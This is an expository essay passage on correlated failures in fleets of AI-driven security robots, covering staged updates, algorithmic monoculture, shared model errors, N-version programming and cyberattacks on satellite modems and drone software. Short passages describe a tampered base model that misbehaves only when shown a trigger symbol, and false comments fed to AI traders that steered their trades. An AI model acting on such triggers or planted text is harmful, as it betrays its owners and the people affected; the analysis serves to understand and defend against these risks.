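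Sometimes hurrying is the right choice. Suppose an update closes a vulnerability, but there is a probability b that the update itself is bad and will stop every robot that installs it. The owner has 1,000 robots and can update them all now, or try the update on 100 for three days first. Let e be the probability that an enemy exploits the vulnerability during those three days and disables the 900 robots still waiting. If the trial always catches a bad update, the expected losses are

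- immediate release: 1,000b
- staged release: 100b + 900e

Staging an update, which means trying it on a small group first, loses fewer robots on average than immediate release whenever a bad update is more likely than an enemy strike on the old flaw during the delay. This holds for any size of fleet or trial group. Suppose the fleet has 1,000 robots and the trial group has 100. If one update in 200 is bad and the enemy has a one in 1,000 chance of striking during the delay, immediate release loses an average of 5 robots and staging about 1.4. If war raises the enemy's chance to one in 50, staging loses an average of 18.5 robots, and the owner should update them all at once. A three-day delay also gives the enemy ample time to prepare an attack, because an AI system can turn a known flaw into a working exploit in half a day.

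The calculation treats a stopped robot and an exploited one as equally bad. If the enemy could turn the robots on their owner, waiting would be even harder to justify. But shortening the trial to one hour would give few enemies enough time to find the flaw and attack, and it would still catch an update that crashes robots as soon as they install it. The owner would do better to build the one-hour trial into the update system in peacetime, so that an officer in a crisis can't skip it.

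## Correlated errors in shared and separate AI models

A staged release will usually catch an update that crashes robots within the hour. It is much less likely to catch a vision model that identifies people correctly almost everywhere but mistakes one rare sight for a threat. Once the owner sends that model to the whole fleet, every robot has the same flaw. Buying models from several makers solves this only if the models have different flaws. Two models have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same inputs more often than they would by chance.

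### Copies of one model

Copies of a trained model do the same arithmetic, so they make the same mistakes when given the same input. However, robots on different streets rarely receive the same image. If the model mistakes an umbrella for a rifle only from one angle, the robots will mostly make this error one at a time, but they may all make it at once on a rainy day if the model's training never covered umbrellas.

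Designers can make copies differ by adding randomness. Most language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, choose among several likely answers instead of always giving the most likely one. To see how much variety this produces, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 Americans to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. Some people could give any valid answer, some could earn a bonus by matching a stranger's answer, and the rest could earn one by differing from it. The models received similar instructions but no money. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

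| Task | Two people | Two runs of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were better than people at matching and worse at differing. Both skills would be useful in a robot force, since robots that had lost radio contact could regroup by choosing the same place, but robots searching a city need to spread out. One model gave matching answers 93% of the time even when told to differ. Models that reason at length before answering did better at differing, as did models that first listed many answers and then picked one at random. More randomness also helped, though it made matching harder, and people still differed more reliably at every setting.

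The players had nothing to tell them apart. A force could solve the problem without changing the model by numbering its robots and assigning each a street. It would be harder to stop an enemy with a copy of the model from predicting where the robots would regroup.

### Why models from different makers err alike

Two different models matched each other less often than two runs of one model, but more often than two people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests that rival models resemble one another because their makers train them on much of the same public internet, adjust them afterwards using similar human ratings, and build them on the same basic design. Strength may also matter, because a weak model makes many mistakes of its own, while a strong model's remaining mistakes may be mostly on cases that mislead every model.

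The effect of shared data is easiest to see with a rare sight. Suppose one street image in 10,000 shows a person on crutches, and a model that has never seen crutches takes them for a weapon. If N is the number of training images and p the share that show crutches, the chance that a random training set contains none is

(1 − p)^N

With 10,000 images, the chance that the set contains no crutches is about 37%. If three makers train on the same set and it contains no crutches, all three models will have the blind spot. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish this kind of failure from failures caused by random choices during training. Retraining with different random choices can produce a model without the second kind of failure, but only more data can supply a missing example. Every additional 23,000 images reduces the chance of having no crutches in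 the set tenfold.

Sharing data can sometimes be better than keeping it separate. If each of the three makers collects its own 10,000 images, the chance that all three sets lack crutches is about 5%, the same as the chance that a shared pool of all 30,000 images lacks them. But each model has a 37% chance of the blind spot if it is trained only on its maker's images, compared with 5% if it is trained on the pool. Three makers with few images may therefore do better to share them, even though any remaining gap will then affect all their models.

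The example assumes that a model always fails on what it has not seen in training. Large models can often interpret an unfamiliar sight from related ones they have seen, so real gaps in training data may do less damage than the example suggests.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term, like "software monoculture", comes from farming, and the usual fear was that an unexpected shock would make every user fail together. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

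Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. A program that both firms can buy ranks the good applicant first 56% of the time, second 22% and third 22%.

If both firms use the program, one of them hires the good applicant whenever the program ranks that person first or second, which happens 78% of the time. If both rely on their own recruiters, and the recruiters err independently, one of them hires the good applicant about 81% of the time. The chance is higher because, when the first firm chooses badly, the second firm's recruiter makes a fresh judgement instead of taking the next name on the same mistaken list. Yet each firm improves its own chances by buying the program, whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and end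 up slightly worse off.

A security force has one owner, who can avoid this problem by deciding for all the units, but only after noticing it. The calculation for the firms also applies to two robots searching three buildings for a fugitive, and the program would score better in a test of one robot at a time.

The component-sharing hypothesis holds that models built from the same components, such as training data or a base model, are more likely to produce correlated results, even if the models are not identical. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, trace the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Rishi Bommasani and others.

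In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later studied real decisions on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which screened applicants with models from one vendor, pymetrics. The vendor trained separate models for its clients, though 42 models served more than one company, and nearly all the models judged applicants by how they played the same online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received ten rejections, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

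For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The pattern of rejections was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. This resembles Scharre's contrast between varied people and uniform machines, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment's invented applicants may have differed less in quality than real ones, and ten recruiters working independently may all reject a weak real applicant. The pymetrics data also record rejections, which are not necessarily mistakes. And every applicant would have passed at least one of the vendor's models if they had applied for every position, even though the models had so much in common.

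### How often rival models make the same mistake

Exam questions have known answers, so they allow a more direct test. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. The models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had nine wrong options. Those models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

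Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing both models would therefore have given a buyer almost no variety.

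Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, and people fall for the most tempting ones too. The study did not compare the models with people, so it can't show how much of the agreement is specific to AI. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models fail together, because it leaves out questions that only one of them got wrong.

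Spiro found that the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about future events, and compared this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. An error here is the difference between the forecast and what happened, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same events. The figures for people also come from different questions, so the method may account for much of the gap between 0.77 and 0.3.

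Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, took more care to separate sensible agreement from shared quirks. They recorded how much each of seven models bought or sold in 64 trading situations, removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more the remaining parts of their trades tended to match. Whether the models came from the same company made no clear difference.

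Only three of the 21 pairs formed by the seven models shared a maker, so this is a weak test of whether the maker matters. Kim and colleagues had far more models and did find an effect. The two studies agree about capability, which makes it harder for a buyer to get useful variety. The two best models on the market may be more alike than their different makers would suggest, and a weaker model may add variety only by making more mistakes.

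Ross and colleagues also calculated how much a user would gain by averaging several models. If each model's leftover behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance for the average of N models is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

This is the earlier formula for a thousand machines in another form. Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the trading test, one model had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010 however many models were included, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. A second model would remove about a quarter of the original variance, and a thousand more would remove only about another quarter.

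### Which differences help

Some differences between models may have nothing to do with how they fail. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared two kinds of difference across 38 models: how much two models differed in the meaning of what they said, and how much they differed in the patterns of their writing. Tieman and Markou measured the second kind with a compression program.

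A compression program shortens a text by exploiting regularities in it. If two texts share many regularities, the program can compress them together into little more space than one of them needs alone. Tieman and Markou collected about 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. They repeated this with the characters scrambled to subtract similarities that came only from using the same characters equally often. Then they gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions and measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer.

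Pairs of models with more different writing patterns shared fewer failures on all ten tests. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for the models' ability and for differences in meaning. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different scored 0.086. Difference in meaning showed no clear link with shared failure after controlling for ability alone.

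A buyer therefore can't assume that two models are independent just because they give different answers in conversation. The compression test might help, since it needs only the models' outputs and no confidential information from their makers. But Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of models chosen this way would be more reliable, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than they would by chance.

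### Misleading inputs

An enemy can deliberately look for errors that models share. Researchers have known for more than a decade that an image altered to fool one vision model often fools others trained for the same task. Models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar cues, such as an outline or a texture, so a pattern that disrupts a cue in one model may disrupt it in others. An enemy could develop a disguise using its own model, then try it against one it has never seen. The disguise may not fool the second model, and one that works in a photograph may fail at another distance or in different light.

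Ross and colleagues ran a similar test with text in a simulated market. They tested three models, two from Anthropic and one from Google, each in its own market with traders who bought and sold at random. With ordinary commentary, the models always traded in the direction that moved the price towards the true value, and prices stayed closer to that value than with random traders alone. Then every AI trader received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. The share of trades in the right direction fell to between 42% and 68%. When AI traders made up the whole market, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone.

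The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience. Even so, the same false text misled models from two companies, and similarity, which had been useful when the information was good, became harmful when it was bad.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers AI agents that all belong to one organisation, a setting closer to a security force than to a set of competing firms. It uses "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It separately lists conformity, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. In a robot force, conformity could lead ten robots to appear to confirm one robot's false report of a gunman, even if some of them use a different vision model.

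### Tampering with a base model

If someone alters a base model before its maker copies it, every copy will contain the change. An employee, a supplier of training data or a foreign intelligence service could make the model behave normally except when shown a particular symbol. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include the symbol, and inspectors could not search for the change as they would for a suspicious line in a program.

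Customising the model for military use might not remove the hidden behaviour, since the new training examples would probably not contain the symbol either. The owner can check that the file in each robot matches the file the maker released, which protects against tampering after the release but not before it. If two suppliers adapted the same base model, their robots could react to the same symbol, and a government that bought from both as a precaution would gain no protection against the hidden behaviour.

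### The case for a shared algorithm

Manish Raghavan, who helped start the debate in 2021, now thinks critics of algorithmic monoculture have overstated their case. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider three objections, mostly using the example of hiring.

The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that it rejects the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A second objection is that a shared algorithm leaves people unable to improve their prospects, or makes the system too easy to game. They find that a shared algorithm may or may not have these effects. An applicant may learn to meet the criteria of a shared algorithm, but may also learn to meet those of one firm's separate algorithm.

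Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the third objection, that varied judges bring more information and are more likely to find talent that others missed. But they point out that human judges are not independent either, since recruiters tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. They also argue that a single algorithm can combine the judgements of many. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms that all used the average of their separate estimates hired better people than firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worst. Hedden and Raghavan accept that building such a combination may cost too much in practice.

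*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a hiring market and reaches a similarly mild conclusion, that there is no grave risk to overall welfare. Firms in a market can look for better information if the shared algorithm works badly for them, which limits the damage.

Much of this defence does not apply to a security force. The number of jobs limits how many people firms can hire, so rejecting one applicant leaves a place for another, but nothing similar limits how many innocent people a force can arrest or shoot. A patrol robot also can't compare models and switch to a better one. And the hiring studies mostly measure average quality, while a ruler or a general may care more about the one day when everything goes wrong.

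Combining models suits a force better than it suits competing firms, because one owner can buy several models and install them all in every robot. Suppose three models each misread one image in 100, and the robot follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000. If all three models share half of their errors, the majority will be wrong about 51 times in 10,000. Combining the models then cuts the error rate to about half instead of about a thirtieth, and nearly all the remaining errors are shared by every robot in the force.

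### From exam questions to armed robots

The measurements above come from language models and hiring software doing civilian tasks: exams, job applications, forecasts, simulated trading and naming flowers. None involved a weapon or a camera on a moving machine, so neither the 60% nor the 0.48 can serve as a beta factor for a robot force. But the reasons for expecting correlated errors aren't specific to these tasks. Every copy of a model has the same faults, and a gap in shared training data can affect a vision model as easily as a chatbot.

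Errors could be less correlated among robots than among models taking an exam. The models all read identical text, while robots see the world from different places through lenses that may be dirty or scratched. A robot can also move and look again, which may correct an error such as mistaking an umbrella for a weapon, if it has not already fired.

The correlation could also be higher. Footage of an enemy's newest tank may be so scarce that every maker in a country trains on the same few hours of it. Robots that share battlefield information, as Ukrainian units do through Delta, may also act on the same false report even if their cameras differ.

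An owner could measure some of this correlation before buying. Suppose two makers' vision models each misread 100 of the same 100,000 patrol recordings. If their errors were independent, the expected number of recordings that both misread would be 0.1, so even five would show that the errors were far from independent. With this test, the owner needn't wait years for a whole force to fail. But it covers only what has already been filmed, and an enemy with a new disguise would have good reason to hide it until the attack.

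## Whether different designs fail independently

A patrol robot also runs ordinary software that steers it, monitors its battery and checks its orders. A government worried about a shared bug could pay several teams to write this software separately, then give each team's version to part of the force. It could also install every version in each robot and have them vote, which engineers call N-version programming. Either plan would work far better if the versions failed independently, and researchers have been testing since the 1980s whether separately written programs do.

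### Students and coding agents

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to read radar data, check 15 geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests, and counted any output that differed from that of a carefully checked reference program as a failure.

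Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does when a computer rounds its numbers. Other students made a mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The angle at one point between the other two can then be either 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot one of the two cases. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the student with the most experience of this kind of software also shared faults with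 other programs.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than one would calculate by assuming independent failures, not that it is useless. They tested only one problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. But their million tests would represent about 20 years of use if the radar detected something unusual every ten minutes.

Writing many versions of a program used to cost too much for most purposes, but language models have made it far cheaper, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code by themselves. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry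 tests.

In the million-test run, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. One program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the expected 115 and makes the excess look smaller than in 1986. Without that program, independence would produce only about 30 joint failures, while at least 419 of the observed ones would remain.

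Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of the programs tested this by measuring the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit.

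Changing the agent system or the language did little to stop faulty programs from failing on exactly the same tests. This happened in 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems (55%), compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%). It also happened in 81 of 146 pairs in different languages (55%).

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and no trio failed more than 419 times. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, one bad program produced more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Discarding that program would have given most of the benefit without any voting. But someone would have had to identify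 it first, which voting doesn't require, and all 48 programs had passed the entry tests.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who never meet might write programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

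E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The first term on the right is what independence would give. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it adds joint failures.

Suppose that versions never fail on 99% of inputs, and that each version fails half the time on the other 1%, the hard inputs. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.5% of 0.5%, or 0.0025%. But both fail a quarter of the time on hard inputs, so they fail together on 0.25% of all inputs, a hundred times as often. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the other version's chance of failing is 50% instead of 0.5%.

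The table extends the example to a force that divides its robots among several such designs. It shows how often all the designs would fail together if every robot received the same input, such as the date on a leap day.

| Designs in the force | All fail, if independent | All fail, with hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 800 |
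| 5 | 1 in 320 billion | 1 in 3,200 |

Using five designs makes total failure 16 times rarer. This is a worthwhile improvement, but total failure would be more than a billion times rarer if the designs failed independently.

Voting inside each robot would not help in this example, because each version is right half the time on a hard input, and so is the majority, however many versions vote. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input, a majority vote of three would fail about 65% of the time, and adding more versions would raise that rate. If only 10% failed, the majority of three would fail less than 3% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is, on average, at least as reliable as a single version as long as no input makes more than half of all programmers' versions fail.

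They also worked through a case they thought realistic, in which a single version fails twice in 10,000 inputs. To get below one failure in a billion by voting, a buyer would need 17 versions, compared with five if the versions failed independently. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so 17 is an illustration rather than a forecast.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a buyer makes the teams use different methods, so that each method has its own hard inputs. With methods A and B, the chance of a joint failure is

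E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In theory, then, two versions built by different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. If one 1% of inputs defeats half of the versions built by method A, and a different 1% defeats half of those built by method B, a version from A and a version from B will never fail on the same input. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the two versions fail together on 0.125% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if they share all of them.

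Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They also warned that if the second method produces much worse programs, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two versions made by the better method. A government that bought a poor robot for the sake of variety could therefore end up with a less reliable force.

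The coding-agent experiment suggests that switching to a new programming language does not change the method much, but a different way of sensing or reasoning might. A printed pattern that makes a camera model detect a rifle would probably not change a radar echo, though a metal toy gun might fool both the camera model and the radar. Ghanem suggests that conventional program analysers and mathematical proofs can catch flaws that AI models share, but only the kinds they were designed to find.

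Ghanem also argues that a buyer should measure independence for each pair of systems instead of inferring it from who made them. Measurement works if failures are fairly common, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 inputs, independence would mean a joint failure once in 10 billion. To be 99% confident that joint failures were that rare, a tester would need to run about 46 billion inputs without one.

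### Rockets and airliners

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It had two units for measuring its position and movement, so that one could take over if the other broke. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units had identical hardware and software. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4 and had never tested it on Ariane 5's flight path. That path produced a number too large for the software to convert, in a calculation that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one followed almost immediately.

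The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the broken unit and switch to the spare. The specification therefore required the processor to stop after any error of this kind, and two units with working hardware shut down. A second supplier might have avoided the faulty conversion, but if its program had made some other error, the same specification would have required its unit to stop too.

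Airbus does more to make its computers differ. Its flight-control system has five computers, any one of which can run the control software, according to *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*. The primary and secondary computers have different processors, with chips from different manufacturers, and different teams wrote their software in different languages. The secondary computers' software is also simpler because it provides only the critical functions.

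On the earlier Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for long. Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Comparing two programs catches every error they do not share, but the system needs a safe way to stop. A robot with a rifle could lower the weapon when its programs disagreed, but a drone flying over a crowd could not safely switch itself off.

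By 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophe caused by a software design fault in systems that ran separately written versions of their software. They considered this only weak evidence for diversity, because a single well-made program might have done as well. In one experiment that followed commercial standards, a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. Boeing, however, chose not to have separate versions written for its 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that it relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

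Even if each aircraft has several different computers, every aircraft in a fleet can have the same set. In November 2025 Airbus had airlines change the software or hardware on about 6,000 A320-family jets, because intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one type of flight-control computer. Each jet's other computers could help keep it in the air, but airlines still had to take thousands of jets out of service for the repair. A force of identical robots, each with several different computers, could face the same kind of recall.

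The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. Four ran the main program, which IBM wrote, and the fifth ran a simpler backup from another company, Rockwell, that could take the shuttle to orbit or bring it home. No crew had to switch to the backup in flight in 135 missions, so nobody knows how well it would have worked in an emergency. In April 1981, a timing error prevented the backup from synchronising with the other four computers and delayed the first launch by two days. Separately written programs that have to work together can fail in ways that a single program would not.

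### Buying a force from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems, including military ones, from several independent providers. Its main fear is treachery rather than bugs, specifically that someone at an AI company could secretly make its models loyal to one person. If five companies each supplied a fifth of a country's robots, a disloyal chief executive at one of them would control only that fifth. Dividing supply this way would also limit the damage if one company released a bad update, had its signing keys stolen or refused to keep working for the government.

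However, a fifth of the robots might be enough for a coup if the others did not intervene. Rulers who divide their human forces can count on some soldiers to resist, because those soldiers would lose out if the plotters won. A robot will resist only if its makers have built it to, and they would have to decide in advance when one company's robots should fire on another's. A mistake in that rule could start a battle within a force that was otherwise working properly. Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

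Splitting the security budget among five suppliers can also make each one easier to attack. And the suppliers may not be fully independent. Ghanem points out that two companies with different owners, managers and engineers may still license the same model or train on the same public code. If all five use coding agents, their programs could easily share an error like the one about circles.

Robots from unrelated companies would still have other things in common. They might all use one firm's chips, and buying chips from several firms would not always help. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw that could let one program read another's private data on processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. The designs were separate, but all of them gained speed by predicting which instructions would come next and starting on them early. The robots might also depend on one communications network, as the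 Navy's drone boats did on Starlink.

Many robots of different designs would probably navigate by GPS. The original GPS signal counts weeks with a ten-bit number, which returns to zero every 1,024 weeks. Most receivers kept working when this happened in April 2019, but New York City's wireless network failed, which cut off some of the police's licence-plate readers. Robots with different software would all go through such a reset on the same night. A second way of navigating, such as matching camera images to a map, would help only if it did not rely on GPS for its starting point.

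Every robot also has to tell genuine orders from false ones, usually by checking a digital signature. If all five companies used the same signature method, anyone who learned to forge its signatures could command the whole force. The government could sign each order by two unrelated methods and build the robots to require both signatures, so a forger would have to break both methods. This would be much cheaper than buying a second kind of robot. But if the government kept both keys on one computer, a thief who got into it could still forge orders.

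The specification is the hardest thing to vary, because a government wants all its robots to follow the same rules. Suppose the rules class anyone who runs from a checkpoint as a threat. Five companies could each write a program that implements the rules correctly, and all five programs would fire on a frightened teenager who ran. Some engineers have had two groups write specifications independently and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote code. The comparison can expose a gap or a contradiction, but not a bad rule that both groups copied from the same policy.

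Forethought wrote its recommendations for democracies, but a ruler who wanted sole control might also like having several suppliers, since no single one could then take over all the robots. However, more suppliers means more engineers who know what the robots are for, and any of them might reveal it, refuse to continue or hide a back door. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Such a leader might keep all five suppliers and make each install the same small program, which would give the leader sole control by putting the leader's orders above everyone else's. A flaw in that program would put all five companies' robots at risk.

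## Cyber operations against networked forces

Armed forces have attacked one another's networks for years, and several operations since 2022 were large enough to show the effects of a shared failure timed by an enemy. Attackers hit satellite modems, drone software, air defences and possibly a city's power supply. None of the targets was an AI-directed force, so the cases are evidence about equipment that soldiers depend on, and only indirectly about armed robots.

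An attacker can disable a force so that it cannot act, or subvert it so that it acts for someone else or on false information. Either attack does more harm if it reaches most of the force, if it lasts, and if someone is ready to take advantage of it. A ten-minute outage, for example, is of little use to an attacker unless someone is already in position to exploit it.

### Satellite modems on the day of an invasion

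On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled much of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The attackers chose the day when an outage would do the most harm, though sources differ on the exact timing. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) places the attack an hour before the invasion. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) dates the first trouble to 03:02 universal time, about 5 a.m. in Kyiv, which is roughly when the first missiles landed.

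The attackers had broken into the system that manages the modems and used it to stop them from connecting. Large numbers of modems dropped off the network across much of Europe in about 45 minutes. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, the attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, in a network with more than 100,000 customers. It hit most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine.

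The damage was limited to the section of the network the attackers had entered, which served consumers and which another company ran on Viasat's behalf. Viasat managed its government customers' service directly, and that service kept working.

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but restoring the modems took far longer, as restoring the computers did after CrowdStrike's bad update. A factory reset could revive a modem, but many customers needed a replacement, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. Thousands of the original modems never came back online.

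The attackers also took control of thousands of modems and used them to flood the network with traffic, which kept other customers from reconnecting. This was subversion on a small scale, because the attackers used the machines against their owners. The modems could only send data.

In March 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for updating modems. But in 2023, after a longer investigation, its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said they had reached a server that delivered software updates and had sent the destructive program from there. If the later account is right, the attack went through the update chain, meaning the servers, keys and procedures through which new software reaches the machines.

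What Russia gained is much less clear. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", and many reporters assumed he meant the army's communications. Zhora later denied this in an interview, Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. He said the army had used satellite links only as a backup and could still coordinate its forces over land lines. Some readers objected that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military said it had too few Viasat modems for their loss to matter much, and that mobile phones had kept working.

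The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, judges that ordinary radio jamming gave Russian forces an edge in the battle for Kyiv, though Russia still lost the battle. Carnegie considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the loss of the modems further worsened Ukraine's front-line communications.

The attack also cut operators' remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept turning. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

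### Two attacks on drone software

In July 2025 hackers attacked the update chain for "1001", Russian software that adapts consumer drones from the Chinese company DJI for war. It removes DJI's flight limits, lets the drones use larger batteries and makes them harder to mislead with false GPS signals. The developers said that about 200,000 drones had received it by March 2025, which probably makes them one of the largest groups of military machines running the same software.

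The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* explains that service centres install the firmware from specially prepared laptops, which get it from a remote server. Hackers broke into the developers' servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut down the distribution system. The developers told operators to disconnect their laptops as a precaution. Drones already in service kept their existing firmware, and no reports emerged of any that crashed or turned back.

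So the attack interrupted the supply of drones but did not affect existing ones. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity expert, said it could limit Russia's ability to field modified drones. That would depend on how long the laptops were out of use, which is not publicly known. If an army lost 3% of its remaining drones each day and could convert no new ones, half would be gone after about 23 days. That is a serious loss, but the army would have weeks to find another way to install the software.

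The developers called the risk of hidden malicious code "extremely low". They would have had reason to reassure their users even if they were unsure, and code waiting for a signal would cause no symptoms until the signal came. If the hackers planted any, there is no public sign that they have used it.

In the autumn of 2026 hackers attacked Quantum Systems, a Bavarian company that makes reconnaissance drones for the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. WinFuture's *Cyberangriff auf Quantum Systems* (2026), drawing on reporting by Der Spiegel, describes a malicious program disguised as an update to Qbase, the software that ground crews use to plan flights of the company's Vector drone. The false update spread from the company's server to those of the Bundeswehr and other customers, but a check caught it before it reached any drone.

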